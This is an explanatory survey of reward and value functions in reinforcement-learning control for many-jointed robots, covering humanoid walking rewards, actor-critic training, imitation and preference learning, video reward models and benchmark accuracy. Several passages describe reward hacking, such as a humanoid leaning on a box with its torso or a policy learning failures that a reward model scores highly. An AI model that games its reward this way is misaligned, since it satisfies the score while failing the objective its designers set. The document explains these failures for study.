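# Neural reward and value functions in reinforcement learning control, and how reliable they are for systems with many degrees of freedom

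## What reward and value functions do in a controller

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to what a controller has just done, and a value function predicts how much reward will follow. The controller is a program that reads a robot's sensors and issues commands many times a second. Its rules come from a training algorithm rather than from engineers. The algorithm tries out actions, usually on many simulated copies of the robot at once, and adjusts the program to increase the total reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, explains in its opening chapter that reward comes first, because without it there would be nothing to predict, but that actions are chosen based on value. Values are much harder to obtain than rewards, because a reward arrives at every step, while the algorithm has to estimate values from long stretches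 of experience and re-estimate them as the behaviour changes.

### One control step of a walking humanoid

The Unitree G1 is a lightweight humanoid with 29 motorised joints: seven in each arm, six in each leg and three at the waist (*SENTINEL*, 2025). In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained one to walk without cameras and published all of the controller's inputs and outputs. The controller runs at 50 steps per second, or 0.02 seconds per step.

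Each control step begins with the state. In a Markov decision process, the mathematical model behind nearly all of this work, the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. Real sensors measure only part of it. The G1's controller receives 29 joint angles, 29 joint velocities and the 29 commands it issued one step earlier, plus three numbers each for the body's rate of rotation, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the velocity the operator requests. These 96 numbers don't include the robot's actual speed over the ground, so another network estimates it from recent readings.

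From these inputs the policy, the part of the controller that chooses actions, computes 29 target joint angles. They are the action. A simple feedback loop running at 200 Hz then converts each target into a motor torque, by a formula that *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives for the same robot:

$$\tau = K_p\,(a - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

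Here $a$ is the target angle, $q$ is the current angle, $\dot{q}$ is the joint velocity, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed stiffness and damping constants. Kim and colleagues set the knee's stiffness to 99.08, so a target 0.1 radians away from a resting knee produces about 9.9 newton-metres. The policy only outputs the 29 numbers at each step. It cannot change the motors and linkages at will, so they are part of the environment in the terms of the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*.

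Physics, real or simulated, then produces the next state, and a formula produces the reward. For the G1 this is a hand-written sum of about two dozen weighted terms. The largest positive one rewards following the commanded velocity:

$$2\,\exp\!\left(-\lVert v_{\text{cmd}} - v\rVert^2 / 0.25^2\right)$$

If the operator asks for 1 m/s, this term adds 1.70 to the reward when the robot moves at 0.9 m/s and 0.04 when it moves at 0.5 m/s. Other terms penalize sliding feet, energy use, abrupt changes of command, a tilted body, or feet less than 30 cm apart. Kim and colleagues tuned the weights partly to suit the learning algorithm, so the weights don't reflect only what the designers want. They trained a second controller with a rival algorithm, and although their main text describes the reward coefficients as shared, their appendix lists different weights for the two controllers, including a penalty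 of 200 for ending an episode early that applies only to the second.

*HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 27 simulated humanoid tasks, multiplies its reward terms instead. The walking reward is the product of four factors, for head height, upright posture, low effort and forward speed. Each factor equals 1 inside a desired range and shrinks outside it, so a robot lying on the floor gets almost no reward, however little effort it uses. The task's stated aim is a speed close to 1 m/s, but the desired range for speed has no upper limit, so a robot that sprints while upright scores as well on speed as one that walks.

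Because of such gaps, *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends rewarding the goal itself and never a means to it. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them and lose the game. This is a small case of reward hacking, in which the optimised score rises while the real objective suffers. Designers of humanoid robots mostly ignore the advice. They reward spacing between the feet, for example, which is a means, because a reward for speed alone gives a falling robot very little to learn from.

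### Return, discounting, V and Q

The return is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues use 0.99 in one simulator and 0.97 in another, to match each simulator's defaults. At 50 steps per second, a reward one second away keeps 61% of its weight under 0.99 but only 22% under 0.97.

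Suppose a robot can lunge or take a moderate step. The lunge earns a reward of 2 and then nothing, because the robot falls. The moderate step earns 1, and the two steps after it earn 1 each, after which the episode ends. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the lunge has a return of 2 and the moderate step has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. These returns are the actions' Q-values. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the policy also chooses the first action. A policy that takes the moderate step 80% of the time and lunges otherwise has a $V$ of 0.8 × 2.71 + 0.2 × 2, or about 2.57.

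A controller would lunge if it compared immediate rewards but step if it compared Q-values. With a discount factor below about 0.62, however, the lunge also has the higher return. Both V and Q are defined for a particular policy, so if the robot's policy later in training makes it stumble more often, the value of standing falls even though the state itself has not changed.

### Actor and critic

A table cannot hold Q for 29 continuous commands. An actor-critic method uses one neural network, the actor, as the policy and another, the critic, to estimate value. *Scalable Exploration for High-Dimensional Continuous Control via Value-Guided Flow* (Wei, Zuo and Sui, 2026) describes the procedure as two alternating updates.

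The critic's update uses one recorded step: a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The algorithm computes a target $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$, where $a'$ is an action that the current policy would take in $s'$, and adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and the target. Suppose the critic's estimate for the moderate step is 2.4. The robot takes the step and receives a reward of 1, and the critic's estimate for the next situation is 1.9. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71, so the estimate moves up from 2.4 towards 2.71. Because the target includes one of the critic's own predictions, which is called bootstrapping, an error in one estimate can spread to others.

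Because the critic is differentiable, the algorithm can compute whether a slightly larger or smaller angle for each of the 29 joint targets would raise Q, and it updates the actor's weights accordingly. This trains the actor to choose actions that the critic scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Repeatedly selecting such actions is one source of overestimation, in which the critic predicts more return than the policy obtains.

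Methods differ in which experience they can learn from. An on-policy method uses only data from the current policy. The most common on-policy method in robotics is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), whose critic usually estimates V. PPO makes an action more likely if it led to more return than V had predicted. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) describes a typical run on the G1, with 1,024 simulated robots, 15,000 updates and 368.6 million steps. Each update uses about half a second of walking from every robot, and PPO then discards that data because the policy that produced it is outdated.

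An off-policy method stores each time step in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so it can learn from the same stumble in many updates. Kim and colleagues use a variant of soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy algorithm that also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. Their buffer holds up to 10 million time steps. Stored data covers more of what the robot could do, but the critic then has to be accurate about actions from many different policies.

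Only the actor runs on the physical robot, so a faulty critic affects the robot through the policy it shapes during training. The exception is controllers that plan with a value network while the robot is moving. In both G1 projects, the critic receives information that the actor lacks, such as the true speed over the ground, which a simulator supplies exactly.

### A network for the reward and a network for the value

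All the rewards so far are formulas, which need measured quantities as inputs. A simulator has the position of every foot, but a camera above a kitchen table provides no number for "the cup is in the sink". A reward model is a neural network that supplies this number by learning to predict the score that people, or a simulator with full information, would assign. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes in video and text and outputs text, to grade progress over a whole attempt at a task from 1 to 5. Because the model grades whole attempts rather than single steps, a value function is still needed to predict the final grade during an attempt, such as halfway through a grasp.

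The reward model represents what the designers want, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow an action. An error in either can produce the same bad action. Suppose the reward model scores a fast fall as progress and gives the lunge a reward of 3 when the true reward is 2. A perfectly accurate critic will then learn a Q-value of 3 for the lunge, higher than the 2.71 of the moderate step, and the policy will lunge. The policy will also lunge if the reward is right but the critic wrongly predicts a Q-value of 3.

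Further training can correct an error in the critic but not one in the reward model. When the robot lunges and receives a reward of 2 followed by nothing, the data shows that the critic's estimate was too high, and training lowers it. The reward model's output is itself the data, so if that output is wrong, more training only makes the critic better at predicting the wrong score. Even for the critic, experience can correct estimates only for actions that have been tried, or for actions similar enough that the network generalises to them.

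The two networks have also been studied on different machines. The humanoid controllers of Kim and colleagues and of Sferrazza and colleagues optimise hand-written rewards and place heavy demands on the critic. Lee and colleagues study manipulation, and their physical experiments use a robot arm.

### Degrees of freedom and action dimension

That arm is a WidowX 250, which has six degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and a two-fingered gripper, according to *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026). Designers separately choose the action dimension, which is the number of continuous commands per step. Commanding every joint and the gripper would take seven numbers, but the policy in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) issues only four to a WidowX 250s. Three move the gripper through space and one opens or closes it, while the gripper always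 points downwards.

| System | Degrees of freedom | Actuators or commands |
|---|---|---|
| WidowX 250 arm | 6, plus gripper | 4 to 7 commands, depending on the set-up |
| Unitree G1 | 29 joints, plus 6 for the free body | 29 joint targets |
| HumanoidBench, H1 body with two hands | 75 | 61 joint targets |
| MyoLeg leg model | 20 | 80 muscles |
| MS-Human-700 | 206 joints, some coupled | 700 muscle-tendon units |

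A walking robot has six degrees of freedom that no motor drives, three for the position of its body and three for its orientation. It can change them only by pushing against its surroundings. Robots with fewer actuators than degrees of freedom are called under-actuated. The main HumanoidBench robot, a full-size humanoid called the Unitree H1, is under-actuated because it has 75 degrees of freedom but takes only 61 commands, 19 for the body and 21 for each hand. Published counts may not be directly comparable. Sferrazza and colleagues also list a G1 robot with 29 degrees of freedom in the body, but that figure appears to include the six that no motor drives, and their G1 takes 37 commands because it has fingers.

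Muscle models are over-actuated, meaning they have more actuators than degrees of freedom. In *Self Model for Embodied Intelligence* (2023), Zuo, He and colleagues built MS-Human-700, a simulated human body with 90 rigid segments, 206 joints and 700 muscle-tendon units. It has more units than a person has muscles (around 640) because it splits wide muscles into several strands. Equations tie some of the joints together, so they don't all move independently. A command sets a muscle's excitation, and force follows with a lag of tens of milliseconds.

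Muscles can only pull, so joints need them in opposing groups, which creates redundancy. Suppose two opposing muscles at the elbow each act on a 4 cm lever. The flexor produces 10 newton-metres by pulling alone with 250 newtons, or by pulling with 500 newtons against 250 from the extensor. The forearm moves identically in both cases, and only the effort and the load inside the joint differ. A reward that scores only the movement therefore gives both patterns the same score. Wei and colleagues point out that this redundancy makes it harder to work out which commands deserve credit for a result. A controller can have fewer commands than muscles. Zuo and colleagues group the torso muscles into clusters in one stage of training, and in a later stage the policy acts in a smaller, learned set of coordinates.

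### Three tests of reliability

"Reliable" can mean three things for a learned reward or value, and a network may pass one test and fail another.

*Accuracy on held-out data* is the easiest to measure. Researchers set some recordings aside before training, then compare the network's scores for them with the correct scores. Lee and colleagues use the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and true grades on their five-point scale, so an error of 1 means the model is off by one grade on average. A critic can be tested in the same way, by comparing its predicted returns with the observed returns on runs it was not trained on.

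*Accuracy on the behaviour that optimisation produces* is harder to achieve, because a policy in training moves towards high scores rather than sampling recordings at random. Suppose a reward model grades 998 of 1,000 held-out attempts perfectly but gives the top grade to two complete failures. Its mean absolute error is only 0.008, but a policy that learns to fail in those two ways will do so every time, and on its attempts the error is 4. Critics have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues trace the problem to combinations of state and action that the data barely covers, where errors compound from update to update. Large action spaces have many such combinations. Even with just two settings per command, the 29 commands of a G1 allow 537 million actions in a single state.

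The designers want *acceptable behaviour of the final controller*. In simulation they can often compute the true reward and use it to score the finished policy. On hardware they count successes and falls, or watch the controller run. Good predictions do not guarantee acceptable behaviour, because a network can perfectly predict a badly chosen reward, such as the walking score with no upper limit on speed. Good predictions are not strictly necessary either. An error does harm when it changes which action ranks highest, but a reward model that doubled every true reward would have a large error on any set of recordings and still rank all policies in the correct order.

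## Learning a reward function from demonstrations, comparisons and video

When no formula measures what the designers want, a reward model has to learn its scores from data that people can supply: recordings of the task done well, judgements about which of two attempts is better, or large collections of video clips, each labelled with a sentence describing the task. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on robot arms and simple simulated bodies, but they have extended the imitation of recorded human movement to a simulated body with 92 muscles.

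### Demonstrations

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward and finds behaviour that scores highly on it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes recorded behaviour and finds a reward under which that behaviour would be close to optimal. A typical IRL algorithm starts with an initial reward, trains a policy on it, and compares the policy with the recordings. It then adjusts the reward so that the recorded behaviour scores higher than the policy's, and repeats. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a survey, notes that each round therefore requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. If each round took the 368.6 million steps of the G1 walking run described earlier, twenty rounds would take more than 7 billion steps.

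Ho and Ermon removed the inner problem in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), a method usually shortened to GAIL. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's data from the policy's. The input is a state $s$ and an action $a$, and the output $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert. In the notation that Geiß, Al-Hafez and colleagues (2024) use in *Exciting Action*, the discriminator minimises

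$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$$

and the policy receives the reward

$$r(s,a) = -\log(1-D(s,a))$$

A pair with $D = 0.9$ gets a reward of 2.30, and a pair with $D = 0.1$ gets 0.11. In each round, as the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes, the algorithm runs the current policy to collect data, takes a gradient step on the discriminator, and then updates the policy using the new reward. The policy update uses trust region policy optimisation, an on-policy predecessor of PPO that limits how much one update can change the policy.

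The reward changes throughout training because it depends on what the policy currently does. If the expert produces a given pair with frequency $p_E$ and the policy produces it with frequency $p_\pi$, the discriminator with the lowest loss is $D = p_E/(p_E + p_\pi)$, and the reward is then $\log(1 + p_E/p_\pi)$. For example, a long stride that makes up 10% of the expert's data but only 1% of the policy's earns 2.40. The same stride earns 0.69 once the policy also uses it 10% of the time, and 0.22 if the policy uses it 40% of the time. A critic trained on this reward has to keep relearning its values, and rewards stored in a replay buffer go out of date.

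If GAIL's training succeeds completely, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything and every action receives the same reward, 0.69. A new policy could learn nothing from that reward, so GAIL's useful product is the policy it has already trained. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully class GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning because it does not recover a reward function.

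Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL, 2018) to produce a reward that outlasts training. They gave the discriminator a fixed structure:

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Because the policy's action probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ appears explicitly, $f$ does not have to change just because the policy does. Within $f$, the network $h$ accounts for how promising a state is, and $g$ is the reward that the designers keep. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as separating the reward from the physics of the training environment. Fu and colleagues tested whether the reward transferred to new agents and environments.

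Adversarial motion priors, introduced by Peng and colleagues in 2021, use the discriminator for only part of the reward:

$$r = w_{\text{task}}\, r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{style}}\, r_{\text{style}}$$

A hand-written task term specifies what the body should do, such as follow a commanded speed. A style term, which comes from a discriminator trained on motion clips, rewards movement that resembles the clips. The style term can replace many of the hand-tuned terms for posture and foot placement in a walking reward. The clips don't have to show the task itself, because the task term specifies it.

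Motion clips record joint positions but not the commands that produced them. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) solves this problem by having the discriminator compare state transitions without actions. Geiß and colleagues also leave out actions, since motion capture contains no muscle commands. In an over-actuated body, this approach does not measure part of the behaviour, such as how hard opposing muscles pull against each other.

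### Comparisons

Demonstrations require someone who can perform the task. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that people struggle to control a non-human body with many degrees of freedom, or even to judge whether a single action in a given state is good. They can more easily watch two short clips and choose the better one. Christiano and colleagues based a training method on these choices in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017).

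Its input is pairs of trajectory segments, which are short sequences of observations and actions, each pair with a person's choice. The reward model gives every step a score, and the scores in a segment add up to a total $R$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts two totals into the probability that a person prefers the first segment:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

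For segments with totals of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first segment and 1.31 if they chose the second. Choosing the second also makes the gradient on the totals almost three times as large and pushes them towards the opposite order. People never score single steps, so the network must learn from many comparisons which steps made a segment good.

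McKinney and colleagues describe the whole procedure as a loop with four phases:

1. The current policy, random at first, acts in the environment, and the algorithm stores segments of its behaviour.
2. A person, or a program that stands in for one, compares pairs of segments.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy using the learned reward, and the loop starts again.

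Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and asked raters to compare the pairs of segments on which the models disagreed most, so that each answer would be informative. McKinney and colleagues picked pairs at random. In both cases the two segments usually begin in different states, because the method does not assume that a robot can return to an arbitrary position. A rater may therefore be comparing a recovery from a stumble with an ordinary stride, and has to judge the behaviour rather than how favourable the starting position was.

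A reward learned from comparisons also changes between rounds, but unlike in GAIL, it changes because new labels are added. A comparison between two recorded segments stays valid whatever the policy does later, so labels accumulate and the reward model can stabilize. The trained network scores individual steps, and designers can freeze and reuse it, although McKinney and colleagues found that frozen rewards often failed to train a new policy.

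The loss depends on how accurately it models human raters. Bradley-Terry assumes that raters err more often the closer the two total rewards are, and McKinney and colleagues caution that these methods can do poorly when real raters behave differently. Their own experiments don't test this problem because they generate choices from a known true reward with the same formula.

### Why many reward functions fit the same data

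A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with any set of demonstrations. The best policy also stays the same if a reward is multiplied by a positive number, or if it gains a bonus of the form $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$, which rewards the robot for reaching a promising state and penalizes it for leaving one. IRL algorithms therefore need an extra rule for choosing among rewards. AIRL's separate network for $h$ is one attempt to keep such bonuses out of the final reward.

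The Bradley-Terry model predicts which of two segments a person will prefer using only the difference between their total rewards. Totals of 102 and 101 therefore give the same probability, 0.73, as totals of 2 and 1. If all segments have equal length, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the loss, but it can change the behaviour. If a walking robot earns 0.5 per step and a fall ends the episode, it does best by staying up. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step means it earns −0.5 per step while walking, so it does best by falling immediately. Keeping every episode the same length removes this problem.

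The scale of the reward can also be undetermined. If raters always choose the segment with the higher true reward, doubling every score in the worked example raises the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88 and lowers the loss, and larger scores lower it further. The data then determines only the order of the segments. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) states that order is sufficient for effective policy optimisation. That is true when each policy leads to one certain outcome, but outcomes are usually uncertain, and then the sizes of the rewards matter too. Suppose a fall is worth 0, walking 2 and running 3. A robot that always walks averages 2, while one that runs half the time and falls half the time averages 1.5. If a learned reward keeps the order but scores running at 5, the second robot averages 2.5 and ranks above the first.

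Behaviour that is missing from the data causes a larger ambiguity. McKinney and colleagues used a small simulated world with two rooms, where the true reward function rewarded an agent for staying in the inner room. The agent that collected the data seldom left that room, so few comparisons involved the outer one. Reward networks could agree with these comparisons and still give parts of the outer room falsely high scores. More comparisons from the inner room would not have shown what the outer room was worth. Averaging five networks reduced the false scores, because the networks tended to be wrong in different places. A body controlled by dozens of commands has far more unvisited states than a world with two rooms.

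### Video

Reward models for video usually learn to estimate progress, the fraction of a task the robot has completed. Unlike RoboReward, newer networks score individual frames, which suits a controller that needs a reward during the attempt. Recordings of successful attempts provide the training labels without manual annotation. In a recording with $T$ frames, frame $t$ is assigned a progress of $t/T$, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5.

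These labels measure time, which only roughly matches progress. If a gripper hovers for two seconds before closing, the labels still rise during the pause. Operators also often keep recording after the task is done, so Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings from each data source to find where the task ended. Failed attempts are harder to label, because progress can rise and fall during them and no simple rule gives a label for each frame.

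*Robometer*, the reward model of Liang and colleagues, adds comparisons so that it can learn from failures as well. It starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters. During training the network receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. The equal length prevents it from using duration as a sign of quality. It outputs a progress estimate and a success estimate for each frame of the first video, and a judgement about which video carries out the instruction better. The loss has a term for each output:

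$$L = L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{success}} + L_{\text{preference}}$$

The network assigns probabilities to ten levels of progress, and the reward is the probability-weighted average of those levels. The success target is 0 for every frame except the last frame of a successful recording. The preference term is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the better video, as in the Bradley-Terry loss.

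No person chooses the better video. The training program builds the pairs by three rules:

- It pairs a successful attempt with a failed or less complete attempt at the same task, and prefers the more successful one.
- It pairs videos of two different tasks with the instruction for one of them. The matching video wins, and the other gets a progress target of zero throughout.
- It takes a successful video and plays part of it backwards, so that a cup just placed in the sink comes out again. The forward version wins, and progress targets fall during the reversed part.

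Christiano and colleagues calculate the preference probability from the reward itself, so every label directly changes the reward. Robometer instead predicts preferences with a separate output, which the controller does not use as its reward. Comparing a success with an unlabelled failure therefore affects the progress score only through the parts of the network that both outputs share. To check whether this indirect effect helps, Liang and colleagues trained versions with and without the preference term. Including the term improved the ranking of attempts even when the training set contained no failures.

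Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, train three separate models from an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. They take 11 frames at equal intervals from each recorded episode and label them 0.0, 0.1 and so on up to 1.0. The progress model outputs one of these eleven numbers, and the completion model outputs 1 or 0. They train both by supervised fine-tuning, which maximises the probability of the correct text answer. The progress model is trained on answers that also include a written explanation, but in use it outputs only the number.

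The third model compares the current frame with an earlier one and returns +1 if the current frame is closer to the goal and −1 if the earlier one is. Wu and colleagues train it with direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to text answers. The score of an answer $y$ is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is its probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a constant. Training raises the score of the answer that matches the order of the frames above the score of the answer that reverses it.

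Wu and colleagues then freeze the models and use them to improve a simulated robot arm that has already learned from demonstrations. One model evaluates the scene every ten control steps, and the arm receives the same reward at each step until the next query. PPO updates the policy from these rewards. Since the labels come from the order of frames in successful episodes or demonstrations, the models get no direct training on failed attempts, which the arm produces constantly while learning. Robometer's failed and reversed videos are meant to provide that training.

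### How many labels each method needs

| Method | What people supply | Reported amount |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL on a 92-muscle body (Geiß and colleagues) | Motion-capture recordings | "Only a few" demonstrations |
| Preference learning (Christiano and colleagues) | Choices between two segments | As little as 1% of the agent's actions |
| Robometer (Liang and colleagues) | Existing videos with task descriptions | Over 1 million trajectories, no new preference labels |
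| Large Reward Models (Wu and colleagues) | Existing videos with task descriptions | 11 frames per episode from 24 datasets, no manual frame labels |

The number of labels does not have to grow with the number of steps, so the 1% figure, which *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) also repeats, is not a fixed rate per step. If it were, the G1 walking run would require people to judge 3.7 million steps, or about 20 hours of footage. McKinney and colleagues increased the training of HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six motors, from 1 million to 8 million steps without collecting more comparisons, but the learned reward became less able to train new policies.

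Demonstrations can also reduce the number of comparisons people have to make. The 2019 survey describes a method by Ibarz and colleagues that first trains the policy on human demonstrations and then assumes that every demonstration is better than every attempt by the agent. Pairing a demonstration with an attempt therefore gives a comparison that nobody has to label, although the assumption fails once the agent outperforms the person.

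The video models need far more data, but most of it already exists, and one model can be used for many tasks. Liang and colleagues point out that most IRL methods need new demonstrations whenever the task changes. They also trained a small version of Robometer on 1,709 successful and 1,929 failed attempts by a simulated arm, and adapted the full model to a new collection of robot failures with about 11,000 trajectories. Little of the million-trajectory dataset shows robots with many joints walking or balancing. Its largest source of recordings from Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoids contributes 9,208 trajectories, less than 1% of the total, and these show manipulation.

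### Reward code written by language models

Large reward models are slow compared with a simulator. Wu and colleagues measured 0.36 seconds for one progress query on a workstation graphics card, and about 7 seconds for a comparison, which includes a written explanation. At one progress query every ten steps, the G1 walking run would need 37 million queries, which would take one card about 154 days if it processed them one at a time. Batching and more cards would shorten this, but a hand-written reward formula takes almost no time.

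The main alternative is to have a language model write the reward formula. Ma and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with Eureka. The language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's variables, then writes several candidate reward functions as code. The system trains a policy on each, keeps the best candidate, and gives the language model statistics on each term of that reward so it can write improved versions. The resulting reward is ordinary code with no trained weights, so it runs quickly on thousands of simulated robots, and engineers can read it and correct a single term.

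*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds a vision-language model to assess videos of the trained policies, since Eureka's statistics do not show how the robot moved. The system divides the instruction into subtasks, writes reward terms for each, trains the candidates, and scores videos of the results from 0 to 1 on every subtask, with an explanation. In one case, a humanoid was supposed to push a box with both hands but leaned on it with its torso. The system reported weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for moving the box by the smaller of the two hands' contact values, so the robot gets no reward for moving the box if either hand is off it.

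This method needs no demonstrations or human labels, but it needs a great deal of simulation. On HumanoidBench the system ran five rounds of eight candidates, with 10 million steps per candidate, for a total of 40 training runs and 400 million steps per task. Using fewer candidates saves computation, but in tests on two tasks the success rate fell from 1.0 with eight candidates per round to 0.20 with one.

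On 12 tabletop tasks with a simulated arm, the Reward Design Agent reached a success rate of 0.90, against 0.87 for Eureka and 0.74 for the benchmark's hand-written rewards. Watching videos therefore added little on short tasks. It did more to improve how closely the robot followed the instruction, especially on humanoids. That result is less reliable, because a vision-language model rated how well the robot followed the instruction, and the agent selects its rewards by a similar kind of judgement.

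Reward code also depends on what the simulator can measure, such as the exact position of a box or the force on each hand. The reward is needed only during training, so a robot can run the trained policy without those measurements. Learning directly on the physical robot is harder, and there a video model may be able to produce a score when reward code cannot. The Reward Design Agent still relies on neural judgement. Its vision-language model chooses among a few dozen finished policies instead of scoring millions of steps, so a policy cannot learn to exploit that model's mistakes step by step during training. However, a mistaken choice by the model can still determine which reward is kept.

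## How accurately learned rewards score robot behaviour

Researchers test the accuracy of reward models almost entirely on recordings of robot arms with grippers, so the results may not carry over to walking humanoids or muscle models.

### RoboRewardBench

Lee and colleagues released the RoboReward models in January 2026 along with RoboRewardBench, a test set of 2,831 episodes from 14 kinds of robot. The five grades describe the final state of an attempt. A grade of 1 means nothing relevant to the task changed, 3 means the robot made good progress but missed a major requirement, and 5 means it met every requirement.

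A thousand of the episodes come from RoboArena, where people run robot policies on tasks they choose and score the results, so its failures are real. The others come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations. Nearly all of those succeed, so Lee and colleagues made artificial failures from them. One person then checked each test example and discarded it if the grade looked wrong. The checker saw the proposed grade and an explanation written by GPT-5 mini, which makes this a weaker check than grading the video afresh. GPT-5 mini also helped produce the artificial failures, which may have raised its own score.

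The table gives the mean absolute error for eight of the 22 models.

| Model | All subsets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

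For comparison, a program that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2 on a test set with equal numbers of each grade. The comparison is rough because RoboRewardBench contains more 1s than other grades, but an error of 0.9 is clearly not small.

The overall error is an average over 23 equally weighted subsets, so RoboArena makes up only 4% of the average despite supplying 35% of the episodes. If every episode counted equally, the errors of RoboReward 8B and GPT-5 mini would be about 0.70 and 0.76, a wider gap than the published 0.026. The extra training that turned Qwen3-VL 8B into RoboReward 8B cut the overall error by 0.227, but it cut the error on RoboArena's genuine attempts by only 0.079.

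Accuracy varies widely between subsets. RoboReward 8B has an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place recordings and 1.39 on recordings of two arms handling a towel. GPT-5's error ranges from 0.21 to 1.37. On Austin VIOLA, a set of table-setting and coffee-making tasks, RoboReward 8B has an error of 1.20, while Gemini 3 Flash, ranked twelfth overall, has an error of 0.10. The subsets other than RoboArena contain only 19 to 100 episodes, so some of this variation is chance. Still, a laboratory that chose the top-ranked model overall could easily get one that is inaccurate for its own robot.

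### Failures made from successful videos

Lee and colleagues turned videos of successes into examples of failure by either changing the instruction or cutting the video short. To change the instruction, they had GPT-5 mini describe the video and plan how it could fall short of other instructions. A small language model then wrote one new instruction for each grade from 1 to 4, and GPT-5 mini checked the set. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success at placing the pepper on a shelf and a complete failure at cleaning the pot. With the original instruction, the video becomes a failure if it is cut before the pepper reaches the pot.

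To measure the effect, they trained the 4-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. The error was 0.845 with both kinds of artificial failure, 1.075 without the shortened videos, and 1.450 without either kind. On RoboArena, the errors were 0.806, 0.813 and 0.797, in the same order, so the artificial failures made little difference to how well the model graded genuine ones.

The rise to 1.450 is less surprising given that, without artificial failures, every Open X-Embodiment video in the training data had the grade 5, so the model had no examples of a lower grade in those scenes. The other 22 test subsets also contain failures made by the same method as the training failures. The experiment shows that a model can learn to recognise mismatched instructions and unfinished videos on many robots, but not that this skill helps it recognise a slipping grasp or a spilled cup.

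### What an average error hides

Two reward models can have the same mean absolute error but affect training differently. Suppose each model scores ten episodes, five complete failures whose correct score is 1 and five successes whose correct score is 5. The first model gives two failures a 2 and two successes a 4, and scores the rest correctly. The second gives one failure a 5 and scores the other nine episodes correctly. Both have a mean absolute error of 0.4. The first model still scores every success above every failure, but the second lets a policy earn the top score by failing in one particular way. If that failure is easier to achieve than the task, training will favour it.

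Lee and colleagues found errors of this size in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained to reason about robots. It gave a 5 to an attempt that left a drawer shut and a 2 to one that opened it. When prompted to describe the failed attempt, it described fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling, neither of which the video clearly shows. The researchers attribute this to the model filling in what usually happens in such a task.

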